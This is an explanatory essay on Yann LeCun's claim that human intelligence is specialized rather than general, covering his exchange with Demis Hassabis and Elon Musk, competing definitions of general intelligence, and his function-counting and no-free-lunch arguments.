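# Yann LeCun's argument that human intelligence is specialized, not general

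## What LeCun said in December 2025, and how Hassabis and Musk replied

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. People usually take the human mind as the model of general intelligence, but LeCun argues that it is specialized, and that its built-in structure makes it good at a limited family of tasks and poor or helpless at others. His claim about the human mind drew attention because several of the richest AI companies say they are working towards "artificial general intelligence", and LeCun thinks the word "general" is a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, told him in public that he was wrong. LeCun answered with a mathematical argument, and Elon Musk took Hassabis's side.

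### The terms and the people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Even an excellent chess program doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Exact definitions vary. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, a Fast Company newsletter, defines it roughly as AI "as smart as human beings at a wide array of tasks". Hassabis has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. All three definitions measure AI against human beings, a practice LeCun objects to.

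Large language models, or LLMs, made AGI a household topic. Developers train an LLM chiefly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. A model that is good at this can also answer questions, write code and hold a conversation, usually after further training on examples of good answers. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both run on such models. LeCun has strong views on whether more of the same training will lead to AGI and on whether "general" is the right word for it. These are separate questions, but he tends to discuss them together.

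LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. A biographical note from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists him as a professor at New York University and Meta's former chief AI scientist. In December 2025 he was leaving Meta after twelve years to start a company called AMI. The company plans to build world models, which are AI systems with an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the AI's own actions. Sullivan, citing the Financial Times, reported that LeCun was trying to raise $585 million.

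Hassabis co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and won a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. His AI company xAI makes a rival language model and, at the time, owned the social network X, where the argument took place. LeCun, Hassabis and Musk therefore each had money or reputation at stake in what people believe about AGI, which is a reason to judge their arguments rather than their standing.

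### The podcast

LeCun made the remark in an interview on *The Information Bottleneck* (2025), hosted by the AI researchers Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush. The episode, released on 15 December, runs for an hour and fifty minutes and is mostly about other topics, such as his new company, the history of training methods, the reorganization of Meta's research, and career advice. The hosts headed their episode notes "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI", using "AGI" in its ordinary sense, though LeCun rejects the term.

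LeCun told them that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because it is really meant "to designate human-level intelligence", and human intelligence is highly specialized. In his view, people do well at some physical tasks and very well at dealing with one another, but they are bad at chess, where a cheap computer beats them, and at arithmetic, where a calculator does. He added that there are tasks "where many other animals are better than we are".

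LeCun said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". In his view, we can make some headway on nearly all the problems we know about because the only problems we can think of are those we can grasp. "There's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine," he said. He mentioned "lots of mathematical arguments for this" and went straight on to conclude that the concept of general intelligence "is complete BS".

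Elsewhere in the interview, LeCun explained what he thinks intelligence is. The Decoder's news report on the quarrel, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, summarizes his view as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. That account doesn't require an intelligent system to be good at everything.

LeCun also attacked the AI industry's methods and timetables, in much the same language. He called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". He called the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs on ever more data, with ever more human correction, "complete bullshit" and said, "It's just never going to work." This forecast is separate from his objection to the word "general", which would stand even if LLMs worked very well. Someone who thinks human intelligence is perfectly general could still share the forecast.

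### The replies on X

On 16 December, a clip of about a minute, including the lines about illusion and BS, appeared on X and spread much more widely than the interview. By 20 December, Sullivan had written about it for Fast Company. He wrote that many people in AI and neuroscience think humans can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially when compared with "machine savants like calculators". Sullivan said he didn't know who was right.

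Hassabis replied on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had used "universal intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to reach its goals across every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis's complaint was that LeCun had shown that people lack universal intelligence and had concluded from this that they lack general intelligence.

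Hassabis conceded that any real, finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. But for him, generality is about what a system could learn in principle. A general architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", provided it also has the data. He had in mind the Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealized computer with unlimited memory. He wrote that human brains approximate one, as do AI foundation models, the large models (including LLMs) that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses. If approximating a Turing machine is enough to count as general, his employer's Gemini models could also be called general.

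Hassabis also wrote that brains are "extremely general" and that nothing else yet found in the universe is as "exquisite and complex". LeCun had pointed to how badly people play chess, but Hassabis found it amazing that they had invented chess at all, along with everything else in modern civilization "from science to 747s!" He acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play perfectly, because he has finite memory and limited time, but wrote that Carlsen's ability is still incredible for a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

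LeCun replied on X the same day that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He repeated his objection to using "general" to mean "human level", because he thinks people are extremely specialized. He granted that a trained person with endless pens and paper could, in theory, carry out any computation, but said that person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems, and that efficiency is what counts when time and memory are limited. He then gave some of the mathematics he had only mentioned on the podcast. He compared the number of functions a brain could implement with the number of possible functions and concluded that people are ridiculously specialized.

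Also on 22 December, Musk wrote only "Demis is right" above Hassabis's post. Webull, a trading platform that carries news, fairly reported this as Musk supporting Hassabis. The post gave the dispute a larger audience but added no argument.

Hassabis and Musk both replied on 22 December 2025, though some accounts mistakenly place the whole exchange in January 2026. The number in the web address of a post on X encodes when it was posted. Hassabis's number corresponds to the early afternoon of 22 December, Greenwich time, and Musk's to about four and a half hours later. In January, LeCun and Hassabis spoke separately at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that each said LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it. LeCun's remarks that month concerned LLMs rather than the word "general", and he and Hassabis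 agreed about the prospects of LLMs much more than their December quarrel might suggest.

In February, LeCun and three co-authors, including the podcast host Shwartz-Ziv, answered Hassabis and Musk by name in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They attribute Hassabis's reasoning to both men, which credits Musk with more than he argued. They deny having confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, as the capacity to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say "humans are not capable of either of these things".

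### What the press added

LeCun accepts human-level AI, meaning AI as good as people in every domain where people are good, as a goal that machines can reach. He doubts that LLMs will get there and scoffs at anyone who expects it within a year or two. According to the notes to the podcast episode, he thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not a human. The February paper sets a higher goal for the field than matching people, namely AI that can learn to exceed them at any task they can do. Much of the coverage attributed claims to LeCun that he didn't make, the worst being that machines could never match people. Crypto India Magazine's headline, "Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash Over Whether AI Can Achieve Human-Level Intelligence", misstates what the two disagreed about.

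*AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash*, a news report, contains a milder version of the error. It describes LeCun's remarks as "effectively dismissing the pursuit of AGI as misguided". This is partly right, since he thinks the term "AGI" and the industry's preferred method are misguided, but he was raising money at the time to build very capable machines with a different method.

Other reports changed LeCun's argument. Crypto India Magazine paraphrased him as saying that biology and evolution specialize intelligence and that "Individuals excel in different areas". Others reported that he called intelligence "shaped by biology and environment", or that he said not everyone can become a mathematical prodigy. None of these phrases appears in the podcast passage or the posts. The closest line in his own published work is in the February paper, which came out two months after the exchange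 and describes how "our biases, genetic makeup, and environment" push people towards human concerns.

The remark about prodigies would also be irrelevant, because it concerns differences between individuals, while LeCun's claim covers the whole species, including prodigies. Hassabis could accept that some people are better at mathematics than others without conceding anything. Goldfeder and colleagues apply the claim to Carlsen himself, arguing that he is good at chess only compared with other people, all of whom are bad at it.

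### The argument in steps

The podcast passage, the reply on X and the February paper each contain part of LeCun's argument. The combined argument, in his terms, follows.

1. When people in AI speak of "general" intelligence, they mean intelligence at the human level. The human mind is their model of what generality is.
2. Of all the tasks that there could be, people can do, or learn to do, only a tiny share. These are mostly tasks that resemble the ones their ancestors needed for survival.
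3. People feel general all the same, because they cannot see the rest. The problems beyond their grasp are also beyond their imagination, so they never count them as failures.
4. Theoretical computing power does not change this. Perhaps a person with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation, but real people have little of either, and within those limits their share of the possible tasks stays tiny.
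5. Human intelligence is therefore specialized, and "general" is the wrong word for it and for any machine that matches it.

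## What "general" can mean, and which meaning LeCun denies

LeCun and Hassabis both used the word "general" as though its meaning were obvious, but people who study intelligence use it in at least five ways, and whether humans are general depends on which one you pick. For example, a plumber who has also learned calculus and plays decent club chess is generally intelligent in some of these senses but not in others. She could not learn a table of a million numbered rows, each marked yes or no by a coin toss. The rows have no pattern, so learning one doesn't help her with the next, and a million separate facts are far too many to memorize.

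### Success at every possible task

In the most demanding sense, a general intelligence does well at every possible task. The table alone is enough to rule out the plumber and everyone else. LeCun denies that people are general in this sense, and he thinks machines can't be either. "There can never be a completely general intelligence," he told James Manyika, a Google executive, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*. He gave the no-free-lunch theorem as his reason.

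Nobody in the dispute disagrees with LeCun about this. Hassabis conceded that finite systems must specialize to some degree. In the philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) assume that no finite being could reach every goal in every environment.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs and chess computers alike. Their idea was to score an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate, and to give simple environments more weight. An environment here is anything that answers actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The full score is

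$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
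- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- $\sum$ means that we multiply reward by weight in each environment and add up the results. $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

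Legg and Hutter defend the weighting by pointing to ordinary intelligence tests. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but answering 58 would lose the mark. They therefore count preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor, as part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

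The plumber's failure with any one table of coin tosses barely lowers her score, because each table has so little weight. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no shorter description, so the table takes about a million bits, and its weight is about 1 divided by 2 to the power of a million. Chess also has a small weight, but its rules fit on a few pages, so it counts for vastly more than the table. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, still gets a very low score, because chess is all it can do. Legg and Hutter show that even a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would outscore it.

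Universal intelligence is a score rather than something a person has or lacks. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. No one knows how people would score, because $K$ is not computable and researchers can only approximate it. Legg and Hutter expected people to cope well with extremely simple environments. They also wrote that much of the human brain handles information from the senses "and thus is quite specialised", and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people. These remarks are a little awkward for Hassabis, because Legg later founded DeepMind with him.

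LeCun and his co-authors deny that people have universal intelligence, which they treat as the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments. This makes universal intelligence a very high threshold, whereas Legg and Hutter had proposed it as a scale.

### Being able in principle to learn anything computable

The plumber meets Hassabis's definition of general, even with the table included, because he asks only what a system could learn given enough time, memory and data. She can copy the table onto 20,000 sheets of paper, at fifty rows a sheet, and look up whichever row you ask about. This would be extremely slow, but his definition sets no time limit.

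LeCun more or less granted on X that people are general in this sense. But in the February paper, Goldfeder and colleagues call the claim about brains "far from an obvious fact" and grant it only for the sake of argument. Either way, LeCun thinks such an ability has little to do with intelligence.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) moved the emphasis from what a system can do to how well it learns. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the learner's priors (the assumptions it starts with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has practised. If two people begin with the same advantages and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this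 definition. A program that plays better than both of them after many millions of games may still rate poorly.

The plumber does very well here, because she has picked up three quite different skills, each from a modest amount of teaching and practice. The table is hardly evidence against her, since even the most efficient learner would have to see all million rows to learn it.

Chollet also built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made up of visual puzzles that rely on a short list of priors, chosen to be close to the ones people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the criticism that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence itself.

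LeCun grants that people have this ability. Goldfeder and colleagues call people remarkably good at adapting and specializing, as long as evolution prepared them for that kind of task, and describe their own goal for AI as closest to Chollet's definition. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, and wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". So he and LeCun see the human mind in much the same way, but only Chollet is willing to call it general.

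### The psychologists' general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists call the common element the general factor, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in this literature refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A species with only four skills would have a *g* if individuals who were good at one tended to be good at the other three. The million-row table couldn't contribute to *g*, because everybody would have to guess, and scores from guessing don't correlate with anything.

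Human test scores do show a general factor, *g*, whatever causes it. LeCun doesn't address *g* and doesn't need to, because it concerns how people differ, and his argument is about what they have in common.

Krakauer's results show how little *g* has to do with breadth. He treated language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Among 19 models on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, against 40–60% in typical human test batteries. The share is higher for the models partly because newer ones beat older ones at nearly everything, and it is not evidence that they have a wider range than people.

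### Did LeCun confuse "general" with "universal"?

Some of LeCun's remarks support Hassabis's charge. LeCun told Manyika that "there cannot be a system that can solve every problem in the world", and added, "So it's the word *general* that I just don't agree with." This objection follows only if "general" means "able to solve every problem". In the same conversation he said people can't have general intelligence, because a 30-dollar gadget can beat them at chess. But losing at chess shows only that people aren't the best at everything, not how much they can learn.

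"Universal" isn't quite the right name for LeCun's standard, because Legg and Hutter discount patternless problems heavily, whereas LeCun wants every problem to count. His reason, as he told Manyika, is that on any measure of complexity almost everything is random, except the few things that measure happens to treat as simple. If simplicity depends on who is measuring, a score weighted by simplicity may favour whoever chose the measure. Legg and Hutter answer that switching from one standard computer to another changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is small for any reasonable choice of computer. I find this convincing for very complex environments, such as the table, where a small change in a million bits makes little difference to the comparison with chess.

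LeCun also made an argument that doesn't involve any confusion, because it doesn't depend on the idea of universal intelligence. On the podcast, as The Decoder reported, he said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible lines of play. This is a claim about what real brains can do with limited resources.

The February paper's answer, that people have neither, shows that it doesn't confuse the terms. Whether it also shows that people lack general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which it defines as adapting to any computable task "given time and resources", depends on how much time and how many resources they get. With unlimited amounts, the plumber can handle the table. The paper gives no reason to think that she can't, and says instead that the idealized case is "missing the point". With the amounts a real person has, she can't handle the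 table, but Hassabis never said she could, and he had brought up Carlsen's finite memory himself.

So the claim that people have neither is too strong. A more defensible claim would have been that people may well be general in Hassabis's sense, but that this sense is the wrong one to care about. LeCun had said roughly that on X.

### Is the human standard circular?

Goldfeder and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on Turing machines. They distinguish two reasons for calling the human mind general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning in the abstract. The other is that people can train for "any" task, whether medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people decide what counts as general by looking at what people do,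 and then present themselves as the model of generality. If "any task" means only "any task that people take up", the list includes plumbing and calculus but not the table, and humans are bound to pass. The same reasoning would show that dolphins are general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar complaint when they ask why apes aren't the standard.

This is a good objection to some of Hassabis's statements. He has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, and that definition can't serve as evidence that humans are general. But the objection doesn't apply to his argument of 22 December, which rested on Turing machines, or to Legg and Hutter's formula, because neither standard refers to humans. It partly applies to Chollet, whose definition doesn't mention people but whose test relies on human priors.

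People can also serve as the standard for general intelligence without a definition. In a *Nature* article summarized by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks hold that we can "recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". They consider people clear examples of general intelligence and say a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. Pointing to an example isn't circular, just as people could point to gold long before anyone knew what it was made of.

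Here, though, there is only one example to study. ARC Prize, the organization behind Chollet's test, calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also accepts that the field has a sample of one. It proposes to list only the properties that any general intelligence would need, and leave out those that people merely happen to have. That is the right thing to attempt, but it's hard to do with a single example. LeCun's complaint has real force here, because studying people won't settle whether a good sense of space is part of general intelligence or just part of being a primate.

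### General by comparison

A better defence of the word is that "general" is a matter of degree. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. The plumber plays chess worse than Deep Blue, but she can do a great many things that Deep Blue can't do at all. Her range is clearly wider, even without a measure designed for humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are critical of the human standard, agree that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

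Comparing people with animals is harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list things that some animals can do and people can't, such as detecting electrical fields in water or dodging softballs while hovering in place. People can also do things that animals can't, so ranking them requires some way of counting tasks and deciding how much each one matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary. People still seem to have a wider range of abilities than bats, since a person can learn many unrelated trades, but that conclusion depends on a human judgment about which differences between tasks are important.

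Goldfeder and colleagues reject this defence, calling Chollet's phrase about being general in a limited sense "an inherent contradiction of terminology". The phrase isn't contradictory, because "general" can be relative. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, but it treats a wide range compared with an eye clinic. LeCun is making a comparison too, but he compares people with the whole space of possible tasks. Any finite system can do only a tiny fraction of those tasks, including the machines he hopes to build. He would accept this and say it's why the word should be dropped. Others can fairly reply that a word that distinguishes plumbers from chess computers is worth keeping.

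### How much of the dispute is vocabulary?

In his reply on X, LeCun described the disagreement as largely one of vocabulary, and he repeated to Manyika that "there is a question of vocabulary". He had just told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* thought it odd that LeCun would accept this but deny that there is such a thing as AGI, because such machines would meet most people's definition of it.

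If LeCun and Hassabis both gave up the word "general", they could say "broad" for the plumber's talent for picking up new skills and "all-capable" for success at every possible task. They would agree that people are broad and that nobody is all-capable, and probably also that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute a great deal. LeCun's conclusion that "general" is the wrong word would no longer apply, because neither of them would be using it.

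His premises would be unaffected, because they are about people, not words. Someone would still have to establish how small a share of the possible tasks people can manage, whether a share that counts every random table is worth calculating, and whether people can notice the gaps in their own abilities. LeCun and Hassabis would still disagree about whether an ability that needs unlimited time is relevant to understanding a brain that has eighty years.

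Goldfeder and colleagues think the word "general" does damage. They answer the objection that they are only arguing about semantics by saying that semantics are "extremely important" in defining the end goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe people are general, they say, will set out to imitate people and neglect useful things that people can't do. The evidence for this claim about researchers' behaviour is thin. They point to several definitions of AGI that take human abilities as the target, but their favourite example of a successful specialized system counts against this. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which people were never much good at, and Hassabis's laboratory built it while openly pursuing AGI.

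## The argument from the number of possible functions

LeCun's premise that people can do only a tiny share of possible tasks would remain even if the word "general" were dropped. He supports it with arithmetic about the eye and with the no-free-lunch theorem. The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less about people than he wants it to.

### Counting the functions

The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. LeCun assumes for simplicity that each fibre is either on or off, so whatever you look at reaches your brain as a string of a million bits. A visual task is a yes-or-no question about the string, such as whether it shows a cat. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible string is a Boolean function, and LeCun asks how many such functions there are.

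A simplified eye with only two fibres can send four signals: both off, only the first on, only the second on, or both on. A Boolean function assigns yes or no to each signal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. One gives yes only if both fibres are on, another gives yes if exactly one is on, and two give the same answer for every signal. Each extra fibre doubles the number of signals and squares the number of functions, so $n$ fibres allow $2^n$ signals and $2^{2^n}$ functions.

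| Fibres | Possible signals | Possible Boolean functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | $2^{64}$, about 18 billion billion |
| 1,000,000 | $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about $10^{301{,}030}$ | $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$, about $2^{10^{301{,}030}}$ |

The number $10^{301{,}030}$ is a 1 followed by 301,030 zeros, and in the bottom right of the table it is only the exponent.

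In his reply on X in December 2025, LeCun compared this with the number of functions a brain can compute. He took the brain to have $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allowed 32 bits to describe each one. That makes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so a brain can have at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different settings. If each setting gives one answer to each signal from the eye, a brain can compute at most that many functions, and probably fewer, because different settings may compute the same one. Their share of all the functions of a million bits, written as a decimal, would need more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe.

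The same figures give the largest number of inputs for which a brain could store any possible function. A function whose answers follow no pattern can only be stored as a full list of them, which takes $2^n$ bits for $n$ inputs. The brain LeCun describes could hold the list for 51 inputs, which takes about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, but not the list for 52, which takes about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$. It could therefore just about store an arbitrary way of sorting black-and-white pictures on a seven-by-seven grid, which has 49 squares. An eight-by-eight grid would need nearly 6,000 times as much storage as that brain has.

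LeCun's figures are rough, but this hardly affects his argument. Thirty-two bits may be more than is needed to store the strength of a synapse, though they don't record which cells it connects. Even if he has underestimated the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand, the limit rises only from 51 inputs to 61.

LeCun had made the argument before, in 2019, on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast, where he offered it as a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". That version used the visual cortex instead of the whole brain and did not estimate its capacity. The transcript of the clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, gives the number of functions as "two to the one million", but the correct figure is $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$. LeCun had just explained that there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of inputs, each with its own output bit, so the smaller figure may be a slip of the tongue or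 a transcription error.

The argument depends on the missing exponent. If there were only $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions, a million bits would be enough to specify any one of them, and a brain with the capacity LeCun assumes could hold billions of such descriptions.

### What the count shows about people

No physical device could do noticeably better. To store an arbitrary function of a million bits, a machine would need about $10^{301{,}030}$ bits of memory. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the observable universe can register about $10^{90}$ bits. A memory of $10^{90}$ bits could hold an arbitrary rule for pictures on a grid of 17 by 17, but not 18 by 18. The argument therefore applies equally to people, dogs, pocket calculators and any machine LeCun might build, so it can't show that the human mind is specialized in a way that other things aren't.

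The count also doesn't help us compare one mind with another, because it can support opposite conclusions. If an animal has half as many synapses as a person, then on LeCun's figures a human brain has $2^{1.6 \times 10^{15}}$ times as many possible settings as the animal's, which would seem to make people vastly more general. But both brains' shares of all possible functions are so close to zero that we could just as well call them equally general. In the 2019 interview, LeCun began to say that people are "only slightly more general than" something, before Fridman interrupted him. That claim is reasonable, but the count doesn't support "slightly".

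A bigger problem is that the count gives every function the same weight. Almost all of them have no pattern to find, like the plumber's million-row table of coin tosses, which is itself a Boolean function of about 20 inputs. There are far fewer short descriptions than long tables, so only a few tables can have a short description. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound that at most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. For twenty or more bits, it is at most one in about half a million.

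Nearly all the tasks people care about are among the exceptions. A brain couldn't store an arbitrary rule for pictures on an eight-by-eight grid, but a child can recognize a letter A drawn on one because the rule for an A is short. Judging the child by the share of all possible rules she can learn is like judging a translator by the share of all possible strings of letters she can translate. Even an excellent translator would score badly, because nearly every string is gibberish.

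LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that most functions look random. He takes this as evidence of how little people can grasp, and he suspects that some of what looks like gibberish has a structure they miss. He may be right about that structure, but the number of possible functions isn't evidence either way, because it would be the same whether or not the functions beyond our reach had any hidden order.

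The count also leaves out learning, because it covers the settings a brain could have but not how the brain gets from one to another. LeCun's $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits come to 400 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen large hard disks. Those disks have as many possible settings as the brain, so they score the same on this measure, although they can't learn anything by themselves. People are impressive because they can pick up a skill when they need it, as Goldfeder and colleagues agree.

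Nobody needs a whole function at once, either. Someone who saw thirty different images a second, day and night, for eighty years would see about 75 billion of them. Storing a yes-or-no answer for each would take 75 billion bits, a tiny part of the capacity LeCun allows. But if the answers followed no pattern, the person would have to be told each one and could only guess the answer for the next image, however much the brain could store.

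### If nothing passes, is anything general?

LeCun can accept that no machine would pass his test, since he thinks nothing could be completely general. He can say that the word "general" therefore applies to nothing, and that engineers shouldn't use it to describe their goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If a definition of AGI covers anything computable, no finite system can meet it. If it covers only a selection of tasks, it "can not truly be said to be general". Hassabis includes anything computable, but he avoids the difficulty by asking only what a system could learn given enough time, memory and data. The dilemma is a stronger objection to calling a brain general within its real limits.

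Another option is to count every function but give some more weight than others. The Legg-Hutter formula does this by favouring simple environments, so random tables hardly affect the score. LeCun would have to argue that simple functions don't deserve the extra weight, or that people are bad at those too, and the number of functions supports neither claim.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem looks like better support, because it is about what a method can achieve rather than what it can store. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved it for search, which means looking through a set of options for a good one. For any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

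$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

- $f$ is one problem. It gives each option a value, and the sum runs over every possible way of doing this.
- $a_1$ and $a_2$ are rules for choosing which option to check next, based on the options checked so far and their values.
- $m$ is the number of different options that the algorithm checks.
- $d_m^y$ is a particular sequence of $m$ values that it might find.
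- $P$ is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly that sequence on that problem. If the algorithm involves no chance, $P$ is always 0 or 1, and each sum simply counts the problems on which the sequence turns up.

Suppose three boxes in a row may each contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements, and you can open two boxes. Ann always opens the left box and then the middle one. Bob starts in the middle, then goes left if he found a coin and right if he didn't. Adapting to what he finds gives Bob no advantage. Across the eight arrangements, he and Ann each get every possible result (two coins, no coins, a coin and then nothing, nothing and then a coin) exactly twice. Bob learns nothing about the other boxes from the one he has opened, because every arrangement counts equally.

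It follows that any measure of success based on the values found, such as the best value so far, has the same average for every algorithm. Wolpert and Macready write in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that "any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged across all possible ..." Averaged over every possible landscape, walking uphill is no better than walking downhill for finding the highest point, because most of these landscapes are a jumble of unrelated heights.

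The proof assumes that there are finitely many options and finitely many values, which is true of anything on a digital computer. It counts repeated checks of the same option as one and ignores running time. It also assumes that the problem stays the same during the search, although a second theorem covers some problems that change. The most important assumption here is that every problem has equal weight.

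Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not all be equally likely, and that they chose equal weights mainly for theoretical reasons. The theorem can also hold without equal weights over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the exact condition for an average that weights a smaller set of problems equally. The theorem holds if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling any problem's values among the options always produces a problem in the set. Real landscapes fail this condition, because if you shuffle the heights on a map of the Alps, the result no longer looks like mountains.

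A related theorem about learning, which Wolpert had published in 1996, is closer to what LeCun needs. As Goldblum and colleagues state it, every learner gets an average of 50% of the unseen examples right across all yes-or-no classification problems. The plumber would do no better than a coin flip on the rows of her table that she hasn't seen, and neither would the best machine.

None of this gives specialists an advantage, because a specialist also averages 50% over all problems, as does a program that ignores its data. Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no single method "works best for every problem", which is true. They then restate this as the claim that a system that devotes limited energy to a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads its energy over infinitely many. That may well be right, but it's a different argument, because Wolpert and Macready's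 theorem leaves out energy and time and would hold even if both were unlimited.

LeCun can fairly conclude from the theorem that success depends on built-in assumptions. When some problems are more likely than others, an algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it matches the likely ones. Wolpert and Macready add that the existence of structure in the world doesn't by itself justify choosing one algorithm over another, because the algorithm has to reflect the particular structure that is there. So if people learn well, their brains must come with assumptions that suit the world they live in.

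### The reply from a structured world

Goldblum and colleagues, who work at LeCun's university, accept that learners need assumptions but deny that each kind of problem needs its own. They argue that real problems from very different fields share a lot of structure, so a learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on many of them.

They first tested whether real data have patterns by trying to compress the labels, which are the answers a model is trained to predict. If a trained model can predict most of the labels, you can replace the list of labels with the model and a list of corrections. If these take up less space than the original list, the labels have patterns. They did this with neural networks on several tables of data and two standard collections of small photographs, and most of the label lists shrank a great deal. They also proved that this can't work for random labels,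 because with enough random data, no model of limited size will do appreciably better than guessing.

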